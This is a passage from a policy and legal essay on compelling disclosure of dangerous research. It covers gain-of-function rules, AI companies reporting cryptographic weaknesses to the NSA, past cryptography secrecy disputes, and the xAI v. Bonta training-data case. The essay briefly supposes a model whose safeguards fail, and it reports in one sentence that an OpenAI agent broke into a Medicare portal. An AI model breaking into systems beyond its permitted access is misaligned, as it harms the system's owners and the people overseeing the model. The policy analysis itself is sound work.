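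The new policy imposes few requirements on publication. For borderline research, the safety plan can require scientists to warn a journal before they submit a paper, or limit how they share information in other ways. If a journal asks, they must describe their precautions. The policy suggests, but does not require, that journals consider extra review of risky papers. This makes sense because the policy tries to prevent the most dangerous experiments, which would leave no results to publish. But preventing an experiment also means losing its benefits. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the prohibited categories are broad enough to hamper the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

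The policy is not yet fully in force. It gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage and 180 days in another, and the shorter deadline passed in mid-November. In late November 2026, *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still described NIH's requirements as pending and the research NIH had flagged as paused.

### Research without federal money

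Nearly all of these duties are conditions of federal funding. The 2014 policy "strongly encouraged" institutions with no federal life-science money to follow it but did not require them to. The 2026 policy does the same, but adds that an institution that ignores the advice may find it harder to get federal money later, which is a weak threat to a company that doesn't want any.

Under the policy, an institution that receives federal life-science funds must check all its life-science research, including privately funded work, and report any dangerous or potentially dangerous work to its main funding agency once a year. Companies count as research institutions, so a biotechnology firm with one federal grant could have to report a project that it paid for itself. The agency treats the report as proprietary business information where appropriate. The 2025 order had called for a public source of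 information about such research, as far as the law and companies' intellectual property allowed. For privately funded projects, the policy instead provides for confidential submission.

The government regulates private laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* explains that some rules depend on the pathogen and others on who funds the research. The pathogen-based rules control who may possess, use or transfer a pathogen, but not what scientists may write about it. The first footnote of the 2026 policy states that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require a new statute. The 2025 order called for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days, but as of July 2026 the policy still left the matter for a working group to explore.

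The biology policy is a poor model for AI. Frontier developers pay for their research with investors' and customers' money, so conditions on research grants would barely affect them. The policy also permits purely computational research, including designing new biological agents on a computer, unless it involves certain foreign countries, institutions or people. The prohibition would not cover a company whose model produced such a design until someone proposed to use federal money to make it in a laboratory.

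### Two orders, two justifications

Under both the nuclear and biological rules, a person who makes a dangerous discovery must describe it to a small body, and the government then limits who else can learn about it. Submission and secrecy often go together, but they are separate policies, and each needs its own argument. So does an order to publish, because research can be important enough to submit without being important enough to publish.

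To justify submission, a government should show that the recipient can keep the research secure and do something useful with it that the owner can't or won't do. To justify publication, it should show that the additional readers would prevent more harm than they would cause. An agency with nobody to read the research has a weak case for demanding it, but the case for publishing it may still be strong if it warns people about a product they use.

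Suppose an AI developer called Linden finds that its model can explain a previously unknown way to make a poison. A government agency could use the details to alert suppliers and prepare hospitals, which is a good reason for Linden to submit them. Members of the public could do almost nothing with the details except misuse them. But Linden's customers would want to know that its safeguards had failed, and other developers would want to test their own models for the same weakness. The government could therefore order Linden to submit the details, keep them secret and publish the fact that the safeguards failed. Public safety would justify all three orders, because each concerns different information or different readers.

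The bird flu papers were a harder case because defenders needed the same details as an attacker, and there were too many defenders to put on a list. AI may be easier in this respect. If Linden found a trick that defeated every company's safeguards, most of the people who could fix the weakness would work for a few developers, and a regulator could plausibly send them the details in confidence. This would work less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because thousands of organisations might need the fix.

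Mandatory submission, compulsory publication and bans on publication also raise different legal objections. Compulsory publication can take property and compel speech, while submission leaves a trade secret intact and does not stop its owner from speaking. A ban on publication is a *prior restraint*, which American courts allow only in extreme cases. The government's one injunction against a magazine over nuclear secrets lasted six months and ended before an appeals court could rule on it. If a law required AI companies to submit dangerous results and also forbade them to publish, the ban would have to meet the standard for prior restraints, even if nobody objected to the submission requirement.

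### Do the controls work?

One objection is that these controls bind only people who cooperate, and someone building a weapon in secret will not report it. The government learned about Morland's article because a well-meaning magazine asked it to check the facts, but a newspaper published Hansen's letter without asking. The bird flu teams and journals also submitted to a board that could not give them orders.

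This is a serious problem if the aim is to catch malicious researchers. But most dangerous results probably come from people who mean no harm, and a rule that makes them pause can prevent accidents. The problem is also less serious for frontier AI, because a handful of large companies do much of the relevant work and would find it hard to hide from a regulator. They could still hide individual results, so an AI law could copy the 2026 biology policy, which audits the researchers who say they have nothing to declare.

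The controls can also come too late. Fouchier had described his findings at a conference in Malta in September 2011, three months before the board's recommendation became public. Reviewers and colleagues had also seen the papers by then, so the board was trying to withdraw information that was already spreading. Later policies sensibly moved the review earlier, to the funding proposal, when a scientist can still change the experiment. Early review cannot catch surprises, so the 24-hour rule is at least as important. AI developers would need a similar rule because they often discover what a model can do only after training it.

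The objection to these controls with the most historical support is that someone else will discover the secret anyway. Five countries had tested hydrogen bombs before Morland wrote his article, and Hansen reached similar conclusions while the injunction was still in force. Two flu laboratories got comparable results at about the same time. Cryptographers have made the same argument against controls on their field. When several groups are close to a discovery, suppressing one paper mostly delays the people who would have read it, including those working on a defence.

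Secrecy can still be useful when independent discovery is possible. The other countries with hydrogen bombs had national weapons programmes, and a terrorist group may be unable to rediscover what a government laboratory can. Delay can also be valuable if somebody uses the time. Six months would be long enough to fix a software flaw, but during the six-month injunction against *The Progressive*, the government had nothing comparable to fix. The born-secret rule is hard to judge overall because its successes would be designs that nobody outside the government has ever seen.

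A secrecy order is therefore easier to defend if it allows time for a specific task, such as repairing a system or making a vaccine, and ends when the task is done or the secret is out. The Atomic Energy Act at least requires the government to keep reviewing what it can safely declassify. An AI law could go further by setting an expiry date for each order and requiring the government, before renewing an order, to show what it had done with the extra time.

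## Encryption weaknesses found by AI companies

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had found mathematical weaknesses in encryption that people use every day. Both companies told the US government without being ordered to. Replacing encryption takes years, and the government was trying to gain time for that work. The dispute since then has been about who else should know and whether the companies should keep looking for weaknesses.

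### What the companies disclosed

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that, in private talks that began over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told two government bodies that they were making faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The two bodies were the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

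In a public notice to operators of sensitive government systems on 2 December, the NSA (2026) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It described the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, as a significant threat, and told operators to speed up their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the White House's cybersecurity office (ONCD), and the agency that helps protect civilian infrastructure (CISA) said that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The two descriptions are compatible if the danger is serious but some way off, though either one could easily mislead a reader who saw it alone.

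Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave their own account three days later, saying that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them. The newer post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and are unaffected. The companies restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also said that the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's recent, publicly available papers on lattice cryptography.

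A few outsiders learned more than the public did. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by the chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, saying that the company had been "briefed on something" but could not give all the details yet. This is *staged disclosure*, in which people who can fix a flaw learn about it before everyone else. The public got a warning and some advice, but not the names of the affected systems.

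### Did the NSA ask for a pause?

On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with it, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether every company complied. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google had also paused, in November, and one of them said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, according to the Reuters story in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

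The government's two notices and the companies' statement don't mention a pause. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But an agency could ask for a pause in codebreaking research without slowing AI as a whole, so this reply doesn't rule out such a request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that the government was right to claim the decision about "who sees what when". Three news organisations have also reported the request, though they may share some sources. The NSA probably asked for something close to a pause, but the terms are unknown.

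The NSA is also considering lasting restrictions, according to Reuters' sources. It might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, limit customers' ability to find weaknesses with commercial models, and see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them.

### The NSA and academic cryptographers

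The NSA has tried to control outside cryptography before. In July 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, wrote to a professional engineering society that was about to hold a symposium. He warned that sharing some cryptography papers with foreigners might break the weapons export law, which covered encryption. The NSA said Meyer had written as a private citizen, but the letter still worried universities. Stanford's lawyers advised the cryptographer Martin Hellman to present his students' papers himself, because the university could defend a professor more easily. At MIT, the inventors of a major new encryption method held back copies of their paper for several months.

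In 1978 the government used a more formal power, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The act lets defence agencies have the patent office order an inventor to keep an invention secret, even if the inventor used no public money. Inventors who disobey can face up to two years in prison. That April, George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received an order covering an encryption device. So did Carl Nicolai and three fellow inventors in Seattle, who had designed a cheap voice scrambler. They complained publicly, and the government lifted Davida's order in June and the Seattle order in October.

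The act limits each order to a year unless the government renews it, and it lets the inventor claim compensation. But it applies only when someone files a patent application. AI companies mostly rely on trade secrecy, so the act would probably miss most findings like those of 2026. Congress made nuclear weapon designs secret from the moment of discovery, but it has never done this for cryptography.

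After these disputes, the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, looked for a compromise. In 1981, a panel convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but researchers could refuse. Davida sat on the panel and dissented, arguing that even voluntary restraints would damage research.

Companies can find it hard to refuse a request from the NSA. In 1989 Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer at Xerox, wrote a paper on new encryption methods. Xerox showed it to the NSA, which asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox complied. A reviewer then passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. The government took no action against Gilmore, so officials probably didn't think the paper was very dangerous. But Xerox sold products to the government and had little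 to gain from refusing the request. AI companies that want government contracts are in a similar position.

### The Bernstein case

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program he had written. Officials classed the program as a munition, which meant he needed a licence to put the source code online, where foreigners could read it. Bernstein sued in 1995. Under the rules that applied by the end of the case, he could have printed the same code in a book without a licence.

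The trial judge held that source code is speech. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Officials had almost unlimited discretion, appeals within the government had no firm deadline, and no court could review the final decision. The court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew its opinion. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules to let people post source code freely if they emailed the government its location. The opinion therefore never became binding precedent, although another appeals court also held in 2000 that source code is speech.

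The change from a licence to an email helps in judging the NSA's idea of a first look. If a company had to send its findings to the agency but could publish at any time, the rule would resemble the email requirement, but if it had to wait for approval, the rule would resemble the licence that the judges rejected. A government lawyer could fairly argue that a working attack on the world's encryption is more dangerous than Bernstein's program, which only protected messages. That difference does not explain why a reviewer should have no deadline or be exempt from judicial review.

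### Legal duties to report software flaws

American law has no general duty to report a weakness in encryption, but the European Union and China both require companies to report some software flaws. The EU's requirement, under the Cyber Resilience Act, took effect on 11 September 2026, and China's in September 2021.

| Rule | What a manufacturer must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
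| EU | A flaw in its product that attackers are already exploiting, or a severe security incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | A national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| China | Any security flaw it learns of in its product | 2 days | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |

Under the EU rule, a manufacturer must send a final report on an exploited flaw within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. It must also tell affected users. The national team normally passes the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale, but it can delay this for security reasons.

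China's rule also generally bars anyone from publishing a flaw before the manufacturer has a fix, or from giving an unpublished flaw to foreigners other than the manufacturer. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used free logging tool, and told the American foundation that maintains it. Most security researchers would want this, because the foundation could fix the flaw. The ministry later suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly.

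Many people worry that China's government uses these reports for hacking. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how reports to the ministry can reach China's main civilian intelligence service. In 2022, Microsoft said that Chinese hackers were using more previously unknown flaws and called the reporting rule a likely reason. This evidence is suggestive, but nobody outside China can easily show that a particular attack began with a mandatory report.

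The worry extends beyond China. While the EU was drafting its law, dozens of security experts signed an open letter warning that governments might use unfixed flaws for spying, and that a collection of such flaws would attract thieves. The NSA reportedly knew about a serious flaw in Windows for more than five years and used it to spy. It warned Microsoft after losing control of its tool for exploiting the flaw, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. Hackers published the tool in April, and in May other attackers used it to spread the WannaCry malware, which disrupted British hospitals whose computers did not have the fix.

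This history makes the NSA an awkward recipient for encryption weaknesses, because it also wants to read other countries' messages. There is no public evidence that it has exploited the 2026 findings. If people followed its advice to replace the affected encryption, the findings would be much less useful for spying. But the agency has made no public promise about how it will use what the companies told it.

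Neither the EU's rule nor China's would have clearly covered the 2026 findings. The EU duty would not have applied because nobody had reported that attackers were exploiting the weaknesses. Both rules also depend on a manufacturer and its product, but a mathematical weakness can affect thousands of products and belongs to no manufacturer.

### Tell the defenders first

Staged disclosure works well when a few organisations can fix a flaw quickly. In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that directs internet users to the right website. He privately told the main software makers, who released fixes together on 8 July. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the details for a month, but the details were public within two weeks. By then, many operators had installed the fix.

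Encryption is a harder case because too many people would have to be told. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, and presumably few organisations know more about the problem. The NSA also points out that some devices can't be updated, so their owners will need new hardware. Keeping the details secret until everyone is ready may mean keeping them secret for a decade.

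A government can reduce this problem by warning the public without giving the details, as the NSA did. Companies can install the newer encryption without knowing how an attack works. According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can, so an early warning would also reduce how many they collect.

Without details, people can't easily check a warning or tell how urgent it is. Edoardo Persichetti, an outside cryptographer, said he was "fairly surprised" to see such a warning from the NSA (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell dramatically after the announcement. A warning also gives attackers a hint about where to look, and they now have AI models to help them.

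### Publish, because others will find it

Cryptographers generally trust an encryption method only after many people have tried and failed to break it. On this view, a company that finds a weakness should publish it reasonably soon, because someone else will find it anyway and may keep it secret.

There is good evidence for independent discovery in this field. By 1974, British government mathematicians had secretly invented the main ideas of public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely. American academics had published the same ideas by 1978. In the 1970s, IBM researchers also discovered a powerful way to attack many encryption methods. They kept it secret after talking to the NSA, and two Israeli academics published it in 1990. The secret lasted about sixteen years, so independent discovery can be slow. But IBM had protected only its own method from the attack, and in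 1987 engineers at the Japanese company NTT, who did not know about the attack, published a method that turned out to be very vulnerable to it.

OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that the next discovery may not take sixteen years. The companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones, and said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. If both figures are right, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. This comparison is rough, because a general lead in AI doesn't show when a Chinese company will look for a particular weakness.

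The argument that others will rediscover a weakness supports disclosing that it exists more strongly than it supports publishing the method. If rivals are 90 days from finding the method, releasing it today gives attackers 90 extra days, and few defenders could replace their encryption in that time.

### Restrict the research

Some officials would prefer that companies not make these discoveries for now. Results in a company's files can be stolen, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal them. Pausing the research also gives defenders time to replace the old encryption. This argument is better than it may sound, because people usually look for flaws early in order to fix them, and defenders can decide to replace the encryption without finding every flaw in it.

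But the security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work instead, since "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that major companies and independent experts think the controls would harm national security. A clearance requirement would also exclude many of the best people. AI companies employ experts from all over the world, and one of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work.

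Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on cryptography, takes a position between these camps. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the article in their joint statement to support the point that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Including this point suggests that someone may have asked the companies to slow down.

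Goldwasser's position seems right for research on the newer encryption. If it has a weakness too, everyone needs to find out before they finish switching to it. The case for continuing to work on the old encryption is weaker, although a better estimate of how soon it will fail would help defenders decide what to replace first. A general pause on cryptography research would stop both kinds of work. Limiting what customers can do with commercial models is easier to justify, and both companies say they are already adding safeguards against new attacks on widely used encryption.

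### What could an order add?

The companies reported these findings voluntarily, but this is poor evidence that companies will disclose hazards in their own products without being ordered to. Both had unusually good reasons to report. The weaknesses were in mathematics that other people invented decades ago, so reporting them embarrassed nobody at either company, and both companies depend on the same encryption. By contrast, when OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, the company took about four weeks to tell the agency responsible.

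Even here, outsiders cannot verify that the companies acted promptly, because the companies are withholding the dates of discovery. An order could set a deadline and require the companies to keep a confidential record of when they found each weakness. It would also apply to developers that might not come forward, including smaller ones with less to gain from good relations with the government.

Deciding what should trigger the duty to report would be difficult. Progress in mathematics is gradual, and the companies first told the government about faster progress than expected, not a finished attack. Requiring a report only once an attack works could bring it too late, while requiring one for any progress would send the NSA a lot of ordinary mathematics. The low standard in American chemical law might work here. Companies would have to report once they had reasonable support for thinking that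 widely used encryption had become substantially weaker.

An order, unlike an informal request, could also bind the government. The reported pause has no published terms, no known end date and no court to review it. VandeHei, who approves of the NSA's approach, still compares its quiet scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". The wider federal framework for reviewing models is also informal. A statute could, for example, require the NSA to disclose a reported weakness within 30 days to organisations that can repair the affected systems, and forbid the agency to use it for spying. It could also make any pause expire after 90 days unless a judge extended it. Altman may be right that the government should decide who sees what, but Congress could still set rules for those decisions.

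Without limits like these, the threat of a months-long pause would give companies another reason not to look for weaknesses. Congress could reduce this risk by directing reports to a civilian agency that does not spy, such as CISA. But according to VandeHei, the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to deal with an encryption crisis, so the civilian agency would probably have to ask it for help.

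## xAI's lawsuit against California's training-data law

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires AI developers to post a summary of the data they used to build their models. Elon Musk's company xAI sued three days before that to stop the state from enforcing it. *xAI v. Bonta*, named after California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is the first major constitutional test of a law that makes AI companies publish what they call trade secrets. The same constitutional rules would apply to a duty to publish safety tests, although AB 2013 isn't a safety law.

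### What AB 2013 requires

The law covers generative AI systems that Californians can use, including free ones. For each system, the developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training data that addresses twelve topics. These include where the data came from, roughly how much there was, whether the developer bought or licensed it, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it. The developer must also disclose whether it cleaned or modified the data, and why. A company that removed papers on dangerous viruses to keep its model from learning from them would probably have to disclose this safety method, but only in outline.

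*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the law exempts some security, aviation and defence systems but not small companies. The law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

AB 2013 is easier to attack because it has no exception for trade secrets, as Hattingh (2026) points out in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, and because it applies to systems released since 1 January 2022, more than two years before California passed it.

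OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries instead of suing. OpenAI's summary describes all its systems together and names broad sources: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic (computer-generated) data. xAI also posted a broad summary. Competitors would learn very little from summaries like these, as would researchers trying to find out whether a model had trained on a particular dataset. It is not yet clear whether California will accept the summaries or demand more detail.

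### The takings claim

In its complaint, xAI called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI wants to keep secret its judgement about which datasets to use and how to use them.

xAI argues that the law takes this property outright, as if the state had seized land for a road. Hattingh, who writes for the Institute for Law & AI, knows of nobody who has won that argument for a trade secret. Judge Selya accepted something close to it in the Massachusetts cigarette case, but no other judge joined that opinion. xAI's fallback is that the law is a taking under the Penn Central factors.

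Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary would reveal much of value. If xAI had invented a better way to filter data, it could disclose that it filters its data without explaining how. California told the court that xAI "should have expected that it would face increased regulatory scrutiny". xAI quotes this line in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a separate Supreme Court case about drug prices. The Ninth Circuit had ruled against drug companies in that case, *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), reasoning that companies in a "highly regulated" industry have little reason to expect secrecy.

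That reasoning fits AI badly. When xAI started in 2023, almost no law regulated AI models specifically. If expecting some future regulation were enough to defeat a claim, no new industry could bring one. Hattingh makes a better argument for California: the state already requires disclosures about products from cleaning fluids to cookware, and the law has no tradition of protecting summaries of training data. xAI also relies on Monsanto, in which the company's expectations survived decades of pesticide regulation. But those expectations came from an explicit promise in a statute, and xAI received no such promise.

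California can also argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state. Hattingh considers this argument much weaker for models released before the law existed, since their developers can no longer decide not to release them.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal trial court in central California refused to issue a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law while the case continued. He did not need to resolve most of the dispute to do so. He accepted that datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not shown in its "generalized, abstract" pleading that its own were, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* reports that he also thought xAI had not shown that its data or methods were more sensitive than its competitors'.

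xAI was in an awkward position, because it is hard to prove that something is a valuable secret without describing it. But companies can ask a court to keep such evidence sealed. PTC lost its case against the European Medicines Agency for a similar reason, having never identified a passage that would harm it.

### Three tests for compelled speech

xAI's other main claim is that AB 2013 compels speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it protects companies too. Whether a duty to publish survives depends heavily on which of three tests the court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe them as follows:

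| Test | When courts apply it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome |

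Courts rarely uphold laws under strict scrutiny, but they uphold most disclosure laws under *Zauderer*. Outcomes under *Central Hudson*, also called intermediate scrutiny, are harder to predict. That test comes from a 1980 case about a ban on advertising by electric utilities. *Zauderer* (1985) concerned a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. Ohio required such adverts to mention that a losing client might still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court upheld the rule because an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding such facts.

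Both easier tests apply only to commercial speech, which the Supreme Court has usually defined as speech that proposes a sale. A report that a company writes only because the law requires it fits that definition poorly. In the drug-price case, which concerned an Oregon law requiring manufacturers to explain their prices, the Ninth Circuit held that the required reports still counted as commercial speech because they gave buyers economic information about particular products. The law survived *Central Hudson*, so the court did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied.

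Since 2018 it has also become harder to tell which facts are "uncontroversial". That year, in *NIFLA v. Becerra*, the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that required pregnancy centres opposed to abortion to post notices about state services, including abortion. The Court said abortion was anything but an uncontroversial topic. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit still applied *Zauderer* to uphold a local rule that phone shops warn customers about radiation from phones carried in a pocket, reasoning that the warning did not make shops take sides in a "heated political controversy". But courts later blocked cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, and for the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risks.

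The later rulings are a serious obstacle to requiring AI companies to publish hazard findings. Experts disagree about what many tests of dangerous abilities show, so a developer could call almost any alarming result controversial.

### Reports the Ninth Circuit has blocked

In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a different California reporting law in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. The law made social media companies report how they moderated categories of content such as hate speech, racism and misinformation. X Corp., Musk's social media company, sued. The trial judge had let the law stand under *Zauderer*, but the appeals judges applied strict scrutiny. They accepted that a company's existing terms of service and moderation policies might be commercial speech, but found that reports on the state's chosen categories were not, because they would reveal the company's opinions on "intensely debated and politically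 fraught topics".

The same court blocked a requirement that online services report on the risks their products posed to children and the steps they took to reduce those risks. It held that the requirement made businesses "opine on" harm, which was not commercial speech. California had promised to keep the reports confidential, so requiring a company to write down its opinions can raise a First Amendment problem even if only the government sees them.

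This second case is uncomfortably close to AI safety reporting, in which a company must also assess how its product might hurt people and what it is doing about it. California could respond that the reports on risks to children concerned harmful content, meaning other people's speech, which raised a concern about censorship. Testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon raises that concern much less. The distinction is sensible, but the Ninth Circuit has not yet had to apply it to an AI safety law.

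### How Judge Bernal ruled on speech and vagueness

Bernal thought AB 2013 probably regulated commercial speech because it gave people information they could use to choose between models. He gave the example of a consumer who wants to know whether a model was trained on medical or scientific data before relying on it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* quotes the order at length.

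xAI argued that California's real aim was political, and pointed to language in the bill's history about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal answered that the phrase came from a trade union federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator, and that nothing in the law tried to influence what models say. The company also objected that the law's exemptions discriminated by content. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI calls that argument weak, since exempting security and defence systems does not obviously favour any message.

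Bernal then applied *Central Hudson*. He was inclined to think the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, but noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the 2019 phone ruling. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting California, told the Ninth Circuit that the 2019 decision "squarely" addressed whether *Zauderer* applies when the government is not trying to prevent deception, and held that it does.

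Under *Central Hudson*, Bernal said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the summaries. But he thought the evidence might eventually show that they were of little use, or that California had asked for more than it needed. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning its speech claim, but an injunction required it to show that it was likely to win. Bernal therefore left AB 2013 in force without finding it constitutional.

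xAI claimed that the law was too vague for companies to tell what it required of them. It objected that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point" and that its list of topics is open-ended. Bernal replied that the list is precise and that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint. He postponed deciding whether the law treats "training" data differently from "development" data.

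### The appeal

xAI told the Ninth Circuit in May that Bernal's decision was "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. It wants strict scrutiny. It also argued that the only interest California had asserted was "consumer curiosity", which even Bernal agreed is not enough, as MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports.

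xAI makes the broader case in its Supreme Court brief. It would confine commercial speech to proposals for a sale, and *Zauderer* to the correction of misleading adverts. Otherwise, it warns, a state could make any company disclose anything a customer might like to know, such as how many hours junior bankers at Goldman Sachs work. This is a fair challenge, because nearly every fact about a company could influence some buyer. But *Central Hudson* does set limits if judges apply it seriously. A state has to show that its interest is substantial and that a narrower disclosure wouldn't do.

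In its July brief, California called the summaries "classic commercial speech" and asked for a less demanding test, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, which supported California, compared the summaries to an ingredient label and asked specifically for the *Zauderer* test. It added that xAI had itself likened training data to ingredients at a February hearing, when arguing that the data were trade secrets. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another brief supporting California, which asked for relaxed review of laws that promote accurate information about products.

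The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) also argues that xAI's case is weaker because the company has already posted a summary, with no apparent harm to its business. But the lack of harm from a vague summary doesn't show that a more detailed one would be harmless. In its reply, xAI said that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. That danger is more realistic if California demands more detail than the companies have given so far.

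The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI, which cites Reuters. Her question resembles xAI's argument, but judges often press the side they end up supporting. As of 28 November the court had not ruled, and Bernal had paused the rest of the case pending the ruling.

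### What the tests would mean for safety results

Suppose California ordered developers to run a standard test of whether their models help beginners make biological weapons, and to publish the score. Under strict scrutiny, preventing biological attacks would surely count as a compelling interest. But a developer would argue that a confidential report to a regulator would serve that interest just as well. The state would then have the difficult but possible task of showing what publication adds, for instance that outside scientists catch mistakes the regulator misses, as they did with Study 329.

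The developer could make the same argument under *Central Hudson*, but the state could answer it more easily and would probably win with decent evidence. The state would very likely win under *Zauderer*, unless the court decided that scientific disagreement about the test made the score controversial.

If the order also made each developer declare whether its model was too dangerous to release, that declaration would be much closer to the opinions at issue in *X Corp.*, and the state could easily lose under any test. Sokhansanj and Arnold therefore advise legislators to ask for facts and not judgements. This is good legal advice, but people may not be able to work out from a bare score whether to worry.

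A law could avoid some of this by borrowing registration from drug trials. Developers would set a threshold before the test and publish both the threshold and whether the model crossed it. Whether a score exceeded a company's own limit is a fact, similar to the "existing policies" that the *X Corp.* judges thought might be commercial speech. A company could still set a very high threshold, but the public would be able to see it.

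Courts may also be more reluctant to compel disclosure of hazard findings than of training-data summaries. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are more cautious about disclosures that make a product look harmful than about ones that explain how it works, though they stress that this is not a formal rule. In its Supreme Court brief, xAI says a company may keep to itself what its "internal analysis shows about a product's efficacy and its flaws", even if consumers want to know. If a court accepted that position, developers would have a strong argument for withholding unfavourable test results.

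A footnote in the same brief concedes that "health and safety warnings" may fall under *Zauderer* because of their long history. A state could use this concession to defend requiring a short warning that a model's safeguards had failed. It would help less in defending a duty to publish a full test report, since governments have required warnings on dangerous products for far longer than they have required AI test results.

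### What the case can settle

If California wins, it would show that a state can probably demand a broad description of what went into a model, which is much less than ordering a company to publish detailed safety research. Hattingh notes that specific "nuts and bolts" information is much easier to claim as a trade secret than a general summary. A working method for detecting deceptive reasoning is this kind of information, and its owner could describe the secret far more precisely than xAI described its own. The Ninth Circuit could also rule for California only because xAI's complaint was too vague, and that ruling would be weak evidence of how better-prepared claims would fare.

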